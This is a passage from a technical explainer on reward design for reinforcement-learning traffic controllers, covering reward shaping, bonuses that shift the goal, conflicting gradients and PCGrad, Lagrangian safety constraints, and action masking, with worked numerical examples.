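Here $W_t$ is the total time that vehicles now approaching the intersection have waited since entering the road. When a vehicle crosses the intersection, the total no longer includes any of its waiting time.

This looks like potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -W$, but the shaping formula would give $W_t - \gamma W_{t+1}$. The difference between the two is a small penalty on the level of waiting:

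$$W_t - W_{t+1} = \underbrace{(W_t - \gamma W_{t+1})}_{\text{shaping}} - (1-\gamma)W_{t+1}$$

The shaping part adds up to $W_0$, which no policy can affect, so over a long run the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(W_t - W_{t+1}) = W_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t W_{t+1}$$

If the change in waiting is the only term in the reward, it therefore ranks policies exactly as a penalty of $-W_{t+1}$ would. But when the reward also includes a safety term that counts near misses in each step, the stated weight on waiting is effectively multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is one hundredth at $\gamma = 0.99$.

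Suppose a car waits 60 seconds, or 12 steps, and then leaves. While it waits, the agent loses about 56.8 points after discounting. When it leaves, the agent gets back 60 points, worth 53.2 after discounting. The net loss is 3.6 points, compared with 362 if the agent were penalized at each step for the car's accumulated waiting time.

This can reverse the choice of policy. In the invented example below, a near miss carries a penalty of 100 points, and both policies start from the same traffic.

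| Policy | Total waiting at any time | Near misses per step | Cost per step, level of waiting | Equivalent cost per step, change in waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 300 s | 0.10 | 300 + 10 = 310 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Cautious | 400 s | 0.05 | 400 + 5 = 405 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The fast policy is best when the reward includes the level of waiting, but the cautious policy is best when it includes the change in waiting, even though the stated weights are the same. If the reward instead measures safety as a change and mobility as a level, the error favours speed. The discount factor also acts as a hidden weight, because raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted reduces the influence of the change-in-waiting term by another factor of ten.

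An engineer can correct for this by dividing the weight on the change by $1-\gamma$, or by using levels throughout. Replacing the change with the exact shaping formula, $W_t - \gamma W_{t+1}$, would be a mistake because it would remove waiting from the goal.

Without discounting, the problem is worse. Over a fixed period of $T$ steps the rewards add up to $W_0 - W_T$, so only the waiting at the end counts. An agent could let thousands of seconds of waiting build up, clear the intersection just before the simulation stops, and outscore one that kept queues short throughout. Discounting only partly fixes this in a short run. At γ = 0.99, if training treats the end of the run as final, waiting at the last step counts about 99 times as much as waiting one step earlier.

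Papers also use the same words for different rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (2018) defines its reward as the change in cumulative waiting time too, but its total includes every vehicle seen since the start, even those that have left. That total never falls, so the agent recovers none of the penalty when a car leaves. In the example above, the penalty for the 60-second wait would be the full 56.8 points, about 16 times the penalty under the 2020 definition.

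The weights in Mirbakhsh and Azizi, 0.5 for safety and 0.25 each for waiting and emissions, are hard to interpret because all three terms are changes. If the number of conflicts is a running count, its change is the number of new conflicts and keeps its full weight, while waiting loses most of its weight because it falls as vehicles leave. The paper calls the conflict count cumulative but also says it decreases after a good decision, which a running count cannot do.

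Penalising the level of waiting and rewarding a fall in waiting rank policies alike over a long run, but the agent that Mundane and colleagues trained on the level failed, while the one they trained on the change did well. The size of the numbers may explain part of the difference. If total waiting stays at 300 seconds, the return is about −30,000 for the level and about zero for the change, so a network trained on the level has to learn this large value before it can detect the small differences between actions. The intersection was also hard to control. Two rule-based controllers did about as badly as the failed agent, which suggests that a controller there either kept up with demand or fell far behind.

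### Additions that change the goal

Bonuses for good behaviour are the most common way to change the goal by accident. If each hourly near miss counts as much as 2 seconds of average delay, B has the highest score of the three policies in the first table. A designer could then add one of two bonuses, each worth up to 10 points. The caution bonus depends on the share of phase changes made with no car close to the stop line, say 90% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The speed bonus depends on the share of vehicles that get through without stopping, say 10% for A, 30% for B and 90% for C.

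| Policy | Near misses per hour | Average delay | Score without bonus | With caution bonus | With speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 52 s | −60 | **−51** | −59 |
| B | 7 | 41 s | **−55** | −52 | −52 |
| C | 12 | 35 s | −59 | −58 | **−50** |

The caution bonus makes A the best policy and the speed bonus makes C the best, although both reward something that most engineers would want. If the designer had turned either bonus into a potential, the agent would have gained points when the desired condition began and lost them when it ended, and B would have remained the best. MARVEL's bonus for posting the highest limit that the step-down rule allows works like the bonuses in the table, because a sign earns it every minute and never loses it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a single reward for reaching a milestone can also change which behaviour earns most, and that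 a bonus in every step can favour runs that last longer.

Making a reward term nonlinear also changes the goal. Under an exponential speed term like MARVEL's, steady traffic at 45 mph scores 0.52 a minute. Traffic that alternates between 20 and 70 mph from one minute to the next has the same average speed but scores 0.60. The speed term therefore favours uneven traffic, which a safety term based on speed variation discourages.

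Capping a penalty also changes the goal. In *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition*, the signal reward's penalty for average waiting time stops growing above 200 seconds. A steady average of 150 seconds incurs a penalty of 0.525 points per step. If the average is instead 50 seconds half the time and 400 seconds the other half, the mean penalty falls to 0.4375 points per step, even though drivers wait 50% longer on average.

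Rewarding improvements without penalising setbacks is riskier still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal with no deduction for moving away. They calculated that an agent shuttling between two neighbouring cells can collect about 2.0 points after discounting, at least as much as it would earn by reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. A signal agent rewarded for every fall in the queue but not penalised for a rise could similarly collect reward repeatedly by letting a queue form, clearing it and starting again.

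Penalizing risk at every step can encourage either stopping or driving faster. Islam and Li's threat penalty applies only to Go, so it favours stopping whenever there is conflicting traffic. Another reward might deduct one point for every second a vehicle spends inside the intersection, because it could be hit there. A vehicle crossing 20 metres would lose 4 points at 5 metres per second but only 2 at 10 metres per second, so this safety penalty would encourage faster driving.

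### A constant that made learning easier

A harmless change to the reward can still matter a great deal in practice. In *OracleTSC*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to control a traffic signal. Every 10 seconds, the model reads a description of the traffic, writes out its reasoning and chooses a phase. The basic reward was the number of stopped vehicles before the decision minus the number after it. The researchers used this difference because a reward based only on the number of stopped vehicles would have penalised even sensible decisions when demand rose.

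This reward was too weak to learn from. In a test with a small untrained model, nearly 70% of decisions shortened the queue by fewer than 2.5 vehicles, a difference that random arrivals can easily hide. Small reductions still earned positive rewards, so training reinforced mediocre decisions along with good ones. Queues then grew until the intersection was saturated and no choice of phase could clear them.

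Jacob and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant, which they call a reward hurdle. With a hurdle of 2, a decision that removes one vehicle from the queue earns −1 and one that removes five earns +3. They also tried a confidence bonus. The model answers eight times and earns the bonus if its chosen phase agrees with most of the answers and the queue has fallen by more than the hurdle.

| Reward in training | Average travel time | Average queue |
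|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 594.9 s | 138.6 |
| Fall in queue | 391.1 s | 117.0 |
| Fall in queue, hurdle of 2 | 174.8 s | 56.9 |
| Fall in queue, confidence bonus | 204.0 s | 71.1 |
| Fall in queue, hurdle of 3, confidence bonus | 146.9 s | 45.5 |

The hurdle alone cut travel time by more than half compared with the plain reward, but it cannot have changed which policy is best. Every simulation has the same number of decisions, so subtracting 2 from the reward for each decision lowers every policy's total equally. (If good decisions could end a run early, the subtraction would favor policies that finish sooner.) The hurdle affects how training proceeds. The method makes a decision more likely if it earned more reward than a second network predicted, and early on those predictions are poor. The hurdle serves as a crude prediction until the network improves. The confidence bonus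 does change the goal, because it rewards agreement as well as shorter queues.

The hurdle doesn't extend the model's planning horizon. Jacob and colleagues train each decision only on its immediate reward, and the light is yellow for 5 of the 10 seconds after a phase change begins. A switch whose benefit comes half a minute later can therefore look like a mistake.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For the smallest model, travel time was 497.8 seconds with a hurdle of 3.5 but 204.1 seconds with a hurdle of 3.7. Such a large difference from a small adjustment suggests that luck in individual training runs played a part. Three conventional learned controllers outperformed all the language models at this intersection, with travel times of 104 to 117 seconds. The study did not measure safety, so we don't know whether the decisions that cleared the most vehicles also caused more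 hard braking.

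## Why do learning curves oscillate when reward terms conflict?

A learning curve plots an agent's reward against training time. Zhang and colleagues plotted a curve for each reward term of MARVEL, the speed-limit controller for Interstate 24, over three training runs with different random *seeds*, the numbers that determine every chance event in a run. All the terms rose for about 10,000 steps and then fluctuated for the rest of training, although the safety term still tended upward.

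Zhang and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the difficulty of learning to coordinate and to the conflict between the step-down rule and mobility. They don't separate the two causes, and the conflict may not have been the main one, because the safety term itself rewards high limits and a single sign barely affects its own mobility reward when only 5% of drivers comply. The signs together did make the longest queue about 30% longer in a test with the same compliance, so there was some conflict, but even a strong conflict doesn't by itself make a learning curve oscillate.

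### What it means for two terms to conflict

A policy network contains thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of experience, the training program estimates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the reward. These estimates form the *gradient*, and the program moves the parameters a short distance along it. Each reward term has its own gradient.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 1) and the mobility gradient is (−2, 0.5). Increasing the first parameter improves safety and worsens mobility, while increasing the second improves both. With a weight of 0.5 on each term, the program follows

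$$0.5\,(3,\,1) + 0.5\,(-2,\,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.75)$$

We can find how this update affects a term by multiplying the update by the term's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results. Per unit of step size, safety changes by 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.25 and mobility by −2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.625. The weighted total rises by about 0.81 because the gain in safety outweighs the loss in mobility.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. Here the dot product is −5.5 and the angle is about 148 degrees.

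### Why conflict alone lets training settle

Now suppose that a single parameter $x$ sets how cautious a controller is. Safety is $-(1-x)^2$, which is best at $x = 1$, and mobility is $-x^2$, which is best at $x = 0$. With equal weights of 0.5, each update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha(1-2x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $x$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first three updates take it to 0.10, 0.18 and 0.24, and after 20 updates it is 0.49. Safety rises, mobility falls, and both curves flatten out as $x$ approaches 0.5.

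At 0.5, the safety gradient is 1 and the mobility gradient is −1. Training has stopped because these opposite gradients cancel. In general, if the best policy for a weighted sum of two terms is a compromise between them, their gradients at that policy point in opposite directions. A large angle between gradients can therefore be a sign that training has settled.

With $\alpha = 1$, the same controller jumps between 0 and 1 at every update, so safety alternates between −1 and 0 while mobility does the reverse. The weighted total is −0.5 at both points, so a plot of the total alone would be flat, well below the −0.25 that the controller would get at 0.5.

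Yu and colleagues also argue that conflicting gradients are harmful when one gradient is much larger than the other and the curvature is high, but not on their own. High curvature means that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and the agent gains less on that term and loses more on the other than the gradients indicate, because these estimates hold only for very short steps.

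### What keeps the curves moving

Several conditions can turn a conflict between reward terms into lasting oscillations, and MARVEL's training had most of them. One is overly large policy updates. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) notes that a single oversized step can make an agent's performance collapse. MARVEL uses a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in each update. But it trains on each batch of data several times, and every pass can move the policy further.

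*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested the same method on games and found that performance fell when training reused data too often. It recommends at most 10 passes over the data on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones. MARVEL used 15, which is too many if coordinating the signs is as difficult as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

Random variation between batches is another likely cause. MARVEL updated its network every 120 steps, or two simulated hours, so the initial rise took only about 83 updates. The eight signs made 960 decisions between updates. Suppose 300 of these occur in congestion and a sign fails to post 30 in 2% of them. A batch would then contain six mistakes on average, but the number would usually vary between 2 and 11 by chance. Each mistake subtracts 10 points before weighting, so the adaptability total would usually range from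 about −20 to −110 even if the policy never changed.

Such noise also enters the gradient and moves the policy, and it does the most damage where the total reward is nearly flat. Policies A and B in the first table earn the same total reward if each hourly near miss counts as much as 3.67 seconds of average delay. Near such a tie, noise can move the policy as far as a change in the weights would. Training could then drift between A and B, so that safety and mobility both swing while the total reward hardly changes.

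Penalties with a sharp threshold, such as MARVEL's adaptability penalty at 35 mph, add to the noise. If one simulated morning has many readings just below 35 mph and the next has hardly any, the first update pushes the signs strongly towards 30 mph and the second does little to keep them there. Chebyshev scalarisation, which counts only the worst shortfall, can cause similar jumps because, according to Murillo-González and colleagues, its gradient switches abruptly whenever a different objective becomes the worst.

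The reward for a sign's action changes as the other signs learn. For example, a sign may have learned to post 60 behind one that shows 50. If an update makes the downstream sign show 40, posting 60 breaks the step-down rule. The upstream sign observes the new limit, but it can respond only if it has already learned what to do behind a 40. Because all of MARVEL's signs share one network, an update prompted by signs in queued traffic can also change what signs on clear road do.

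In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a single signal-control agent to minimise only delay. Its learning curve stabilised within about 500 simulated hours when the demand pattern stayed the same, and after about 1,250 when training used three patterns. A learning curve can therefore settle despite random arrivals, though more varied traffic delayed it. The learning rate was less than half of MARVEL's and the bonus for trying varied actions was smaller, so the single objective may not be the only reason the curve settled.

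Bindu Vinod (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Freeway Traffic Control*, trained a single agent to control both a ramp signal and a speed limit. The reward penalised total time on the road, the queue on the ramp and vehicles waiting on the main road. The reward fluctuated heavily over 300 training episodes, so lasting swings can occur even when no other agent is learning.

The objectives in that study conflicted. A standard rule-based ramp controller cut total time by 18% compared with no control, but made the ramp queue about 12 times as long. Bindu Vinod attributes the oscillation to this conflict, random traffic, reward terms that respond at different speeds, and *exploration*, the random variation in actions that lets an agent discover better ones. The exploration noise had a scale of 0.3 on actions between 0 and 1, equivalent to 24 km/h on the speed limit, so it may have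 caused some of the oscillation.

### How to find the cause

A pure trade-off makes safety and mobility move in opposite directions, as they do in the example with one parameter. If they fall together, another cause is involved, such as heavier traffic. This lowers speeds and gives signs more chances to make mistakes, so it can lower all three of MARVEL's terms at once. Zhang and colleagues plot the terms separately but don't report how they correlate. The following tests would help explain their curves.

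| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate the terms after the initial rise | They move in opposite directions | The policy is moving along a trade-off |
| Correlate the terms after the initial rise | They rise and fall together | Changing traffic, oversized steps or other agents |
| Run saved policies on identical traffic without exploration | They score about the same | Random traffic or exploration caused the swings |
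| Train one sign while the others keep a saved policy | The swings shrink | The learning signs disturb one another |
| Retrain without the mobility term | Safety still swings | The conflict with mobility isn't needed |
| Halve the step size | The swings shrink | The steps were too large or too noisy |

The correlation should leave out the first 10,000 steps, because all the terms rose during that period and including it would make them appear to move together. It should also use individual runs rather than their average. If three runs each swing by 10 points but at different times, their average swings by only about 6, and adding more seeds smooths it further. More seeds are useful for checking whether the pattern recurs across runs.

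Testing saved policies is probably the best first step because it requires no retraining. A researcher could save MARVEL's network every 1,000 steps and run each version on the same 20 simulated mornings. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the policy itself was changing. This test also shows which version to keep. Bindu Vinod found that a better learning curve did not always mean better performance in testing, since an agent could improve one part of the reward while neglecting others.

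To train one of MARVEL's eight signs while the others stay fixed, researchers would have to give the other seven a saved copy of the shared network. Removing the mobility term requires a full training run, which took Zhang and colleagues about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

Two reward terms conflict when their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, but if the gradient estimates are mostly noise, many pairs will be that far apart by chance. Estimating the safety gradient twice, from separate batches, helps check for this. If those two estimates often conflict with each other, a measured conflict between safety and mobility is weak evidence that the two terms really conflict.

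### Remedies that keep the same goal

The simplest remedies are smaller steps, fewer passes over each batch and larger batches. None of them affects which policy earns the highest return. Averaging the gradient over four times as much data halves its noise but requires four times as much simulation per update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO*, fewer passes and undivided batches worked best on the harder of two cooperative tasks. For MARVEL, cutting the passes from 15 to 5 would be an easy first experiment.

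Another remedy is to estimate the return separately for each reward term. PPO evaluates each action against a second network's estimate of the return. With one estimate for the whole reward, a loss of mobility can hide a gain in safety. Separate estimates keep the two apart, and if they are accurate, they add up to the estimate for the total, so the goal stays the same.

In practice, the results can differ greatly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk while following adjustable preferences, such as saving energy or moving smoothly. In one software framework, separate estimates reduced the average score on the main walking task from 0.76 to 0.41 and the average score across different preferences from 0.76 to 0.57, but changing one preference disturbed the other behaviours less. In a second framework, the walking score was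 almost the same with either method. Huang and colleagues did not establish why the frameworks differed.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) also tested separate estimates on simulated robots. Total reward rose by 2.1% on average across 13 standard tasks but fell by 12% on two custom tasks with extra objectives. Separate estimates are still useful for diagnosis because the program needs them to compute a reliable gradient for each term.

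### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Yu and colleagues proposed changing the gradients directly. Their method, PCGrad, leaves two gradients alone if they agree. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other:

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_m}{\lVert g_m \rVert^2}\,g_m$$

Here $g_s$ and $g_m$ are the safety and mobility gradients, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $\lVert g_m \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $g_m$. Swapping the two gradients in the formula gives the adjusted mobility gradient. In the example with two parameters, the safety gradient (3, 1) becomes about (0.41, 1.65), and the mobility gradient (−2, 0.5) becomes (−0.35, 1.05).

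Some later versions adjust only the gradient of the less important term. Munn and colleagues, for instance, give a robot's main task priority over terms that encourage efficient or realistic movement. *ORPG* (2026), a method for training language models, gives correct answers priority over short ones. The table compares these approaches using the same gradients and equal weights.

| Method | Update | Change in safety | Change in mobility |
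|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.50, 0.75) | +2.25 | −0.63 |
| PCGrad | (0.03, 1.35) | +1.44 | +0.61 |
| Priority to safety | (1.33, 1.03) | +5.00 | −2.14 |
| Priority to mobility | (−0.79, 1.07) | −1.31 | +2.13 |

PCGrad improves both terms by relying almost entirely on the second parameter, but a weighted sum in this case raises the total about 18% faster for an update of the same length. Priority determines whether safety rises or falls, so an engineer who gives one term priority is choosing a trade-off, whatever the stated weights are.

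PCGrad can also change the trade-off, even though it treats the terms equally. In the example with one parameter, suppose training starts at $x = 0.2$. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so PCGrad removes both and $x$ stays at 0.2, while a weighted sum would take it to 0.5. Changing the weights wouldn't move $x$, because PCGrad would still remove both gradients. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex objectives and small enough steps, the method ends either at the best total or at a point where the gradients are directly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because noisy gradient estimates are rarely exactly opposed.

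*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes related methods as correcting the updates while keeping the weighted sum as the objective. The written objective is indeed unchanged, but training can still end at a policy that doesn't maximise it. A smooth learning curve under PCGrad may therefore mean only that training has stopped at a different trade-off between safety and mobility from the one the engineer's weights specify.

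The theoretical guarantee is even weaker for MARVEL because it has three reward terms. *AMPED* (2025) describes an adjusted gradient as guaranteed not to interfere with the other objectives, but *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that this holds only when there are two objectives. With three, removing a gradient's conflict with the third term can bring back its conflict with the second, and the combined update can still make one term worse. Repeating the adjustment until no conflict remains solves this, but the result depends on the order of the terms. *MCPDisCo* (2026) notes that even with two terms, the method doesn't guarantee steady improvement when steps are large or gradients are noisy.

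### How well projection works

Berman and Gal (2026) ran the closest test to MARVEL's situation in *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 16 simulated micro-robots to swim against the flow in an artery. The robots shared one policy network and received three reward terms, for progress, energy efficiency and smooth movement.

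| Reward term | Summed gradients | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Swings between about −15 and +10 | Settles at 6.5 to 7.0 |
| Energy efficiency | Falls to near zero | Settles at 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Smoothness | Falls to near zero | Settles at 0.97 to 0.99 |

The updates in Berman and Gal's experiment were probably unstable, because the progress reward swung widely during training. They conclude that progress dominated the summed gradient and suppressed the other two terms, but if the policy had simply traded efficiency and smoothness for progress, progress should have stayed high. The program computed each update from only four samples, which makes gradients very noisy, and the progress term jumped to +10 or −10 when a robot reached either end of the course. PCGrad clearly helped under these conditions. Larger batches might have helped too, but Berman and Gal didn't test them. The spread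 they report is between four copies of the simulation that trained one policy together, so it doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ.

Munn and colleagues provide broader evidence, with 10 seeds for each method. Their version with priorities earned more total reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard robot tasks, by 4.6% on average. It did significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. Tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.74), as would be expected if conflict had been hindering training.

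However, the method made the results less consistent. On the task with the most conflict, average reward rose from 23 to 33, but the standard deviation between seeds tripled, from 3.8 to 11.4. Training also took up to 54% longer. Priorities hardly mattered on the standard tasks, but on the two custom tasks the average gain was 41% with them, compared with a loss of 17% without them.

In the humanoid experiments by Huang and colleagues, PCGrad added almost nothing. It scored 0.39 on the walking task, compared with 0.41 for a version that also kept the terms separate but added their gradients. The two were equally good at preventing interference between preferences, so keeping the terms separate probably explains most of the difference from ordinary training.

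The method of Murillo-González and colleagues moves towards a weighted sum, which is stable, when many gradients conflict, and back towards the Chebyshev rule when they agree. The Chebyshev rule can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. Moving between the two in this way avoids abrupt jumps, but the trade-off that the agent trains on keeps changing. Methods that adjust the weight on safety to meet a limit can oscillate for a related reason, since the weight can overshoot.

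### Swings in training and flickering signs

A controller can behave steadily on the road even if its learning curve oscillated, because engineers normally stop training before they install it, and its policy no longer changes. Bindu Vinod's agents had unstable learning curves, but once trained they held the ramp signal and the speed limit constant for a whole simulation, though they did no better than leaving the road uncontrolled. MARVEL also behaved steadily in testing despite its uneven training. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not respond to minor traffic disturbances that made the older speed-matching system lower its limits unnecessarily.

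Conversely, a controller with a smooth learning curve can flicker. If its policy switches the sign from 40 to 30 mph when traffic slows to 35 mph, and speeds hover between 34 and 36 mph, the sign may change every minute. Random choice can also cause flicker, since a policy that posts 30 with 60% probability and 40 otherwise would change the sign in almost half of all minutes, even in steady traffic.

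Engineers can fix both problems without smoothing the learning curve. Always posting the most likely limit removes the random changes. If speeds hover around a threshold, engineers can use two thresholds instead, for example lowering the limit to 30 mph when speeds fall below 33 mph and raising it only when they exceed 38 mph. The sign will then sometimes show 30 longer than necessary after the queue clears.

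## When should safety be a limit instead of a reward term?

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in mobility can always make up for a loss of safety. This is one reason a large collision penalty is not the same as a safety constraint, a difference that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* asks its readers to explain. Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise one objective while keeping another within a stated limit, such as eight near misses an hour. Action masking is stricter because it removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Masking suits rules about what the controller itself does, such as which speed limits a sign may show. It can't cap near misses, which also depend on drivers, so designers usually limit the average number.

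### A limit on the average

The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J_m(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_s(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_m$ is the expected return from mobility under policy $\pi$, $J_s$ is the expected safety cost and $d$ is the limit. The usual method combines the two in an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L = J_m(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_s(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, works as a weight on safety. The designer chooses $d$, and the training program adjusts λ after each batch of experience:

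$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K(J_s - d)\big)$$

$K$ sets how fast λ adjusts. When the safety cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and each near miss carries a larger penalty. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and mobility counts for more. The agent still optimizes a weighted sum, but the weight changes during training.

Policies A, B and C from the first table have 4, 7 and 12 near misses an hour and average delays of 52, 41 and 35 seconds. Suppose the limit is 8 near misses an hour, $K$ is 0.25, and the agent always finds the policy that minimizes delay plus λ times near misses.

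| Update | λ before | Best policy | Near misses per hour | Change in λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 12 | 0.25 × 4 = +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | C | 12 | 0.25 × 4 = +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | B | 7 | 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 | 1.75 |

B meets the limit, but λ keeps falling in steps of 0.25 until it reaches 1.00. C is then best again, and λ jumps back to 2.00. The agent repeats this cycle forever, with four updates under B and one under C.

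### Why the multiplier overshoots

A real agent needs many updates to change its policy, so it responds to changes in λ with a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update of λ is what control engineers call integral control, which responds to accumulated error. If near misses fall gradually from 12 to the limit of 8, λ rises at every step and is highest when they reach the limit. By then λ may be far higher than needed to keep them at 8, so they continue to fall. λ then decreases for as long as they stay below the limit, and can end up too low.

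Stooke and colleagues add two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The next table shows how λ changes as near misses fall by one at each update, with $K_I = 0.25$.

| Near misses per hour | λ, ordinary update | λ with $K_P = 0.5$ added |
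|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With the added term, λ is high while near misses are far above the limit and starts falling before they drop to it. The ∂ term acts even earlier. If near misses climb from 5 to 7, it raises λ before they exceed the limit of 8.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots look for goals among hazards. With the ordinary update, the safety cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. The $K_P$ term removed most of the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of $K_I$. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns were lower. The improvement may not carry over to every task. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the method with an ordinary Lagrangian one and found no significant difference, even after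 a lot of tuning.

Traffic agents train in simulation, where an unsafe policy hurts nobody, but the oscillation affects which policy the engineers install. In the example with A, B and C, someone who stopped training at a random point in the cycle would have a one-in-five chance of installing C, which has 50% more near misses than the limit allows. Testing saved policies against the limit would catch this.

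### Why the best policy may need randomness

The cycle between B and C does reduce delay. Running B 80% of the time and C 20% gives exactly 8 near misses an hour and an average delay of 39.8 seconds, compared with 41 for B alone. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy for a constrained problem may have to choose actions at random in some states, up to one state for each limit.

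As with the earlier mixture of fast and cautious policies, no fixed weight will produce this mixture, because B and C only tie when λ is 1.2. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) therefore warns against fixing λ, even at its best value, and solving what remains as an ordinary problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy. It proposes making λ part of the state and updating it while the trained agent runs. A traffic signal that did this would have to count near misses on the road, which ordinary traffic detectors can't do.

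Most agencies would probably install B and accept the extra 1.2 seconds. But removing the randomness can exceed the limit. If the limit were 10, the best mixture would be 40% B and 60% C, and keeping only C because it is used more often would result in 12 near misses an hour.

### What an average hides

The mixture of B and C meets the limit on average but exceeds it one hour in five. *Saute RL* gives figures for a simulated car that must reach a goal.

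| Method | Mean safety cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Limit on the average, with Stooke and colleagues' update | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the average of the worst cases | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the average lowered it but left the worst episodes as bad as before, or worse. Even the method that targets the worst cases had a few very unsafe episodes. The paper's proposed method, which adds safety information to the agent's state, avoided nearly all such episodes but scored about 3% lower on the task than the method with Stooke and colleagues' update.

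Another approach sets a limit in every state. A second neural network computes a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, as *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes for self-driving cars. At a signal, λ(s) could be high when a fast group of cars is close to the stop line and zero when the road is empty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against adding the separate limits together, because that turns them back into a single limit.

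A limit on the average is reasonable for emissions or the length of a ramp queue, where a good hour can offset a bad one, but it is poorly suited to collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits on expected cost still allow violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

### Removing forbidden actions

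A masked agent can't break the step-down rule, whatever it has learned. Suppose the next sign downstream shows 40, so the rule forbids 60 and 70. If the policy network assigns probabilities of 5, 15, 70, 8 and 2% to limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the mask sets the last two probabilities to zero and rescales the others to about 6, 17 and 78%.

Without a mask, MARVEL's penalty left a few violations in simulation, 0.9 per run in the scenario with 5% compliance. Each run had about 6,100 decisions, with 34 signs deciding once a minute for three hours. The controllers on Interstate 24 made 34 million decisions in their first six months, and at the same rate about 5,000 of them would have broken a federal rule. A larger penalty might have reduced that number but would not have guaranteed zero.

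Zhang and colleagues applied the mask only after training, and it barely changed speed variation or queues. One reason is that training with the penalty had already made the signs follow the rule nearly all the time. A mask would change behaviour much more if the policy often chose actions that broke the rule.

Using the mask in training as well can speed up learning, because the agent doesn't try forbidden actions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a signal controller whose mask allows only legal phase changes. It learned faster and more steadily than an unmasked version and earned more reward. But the mask has to be applied before the agent chooses. If a safety mechanism overrides the action afterwards and training credits the agent with the action it originally chose, the agent learns to associate the outcome with an action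 that was never carried out.

Signal designers have several ways to set hard limits:

- *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* fixes the order of phases and lets the agent choose only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. At a signal with four phases, nobody then waits much more than three minutes for a green, so the agent can't abandon a lone car on a side street.
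- In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a separate module coordinates neighbouring signals and decides which phases each may use. A mask enforces its decision, and the agent picks from what is left.
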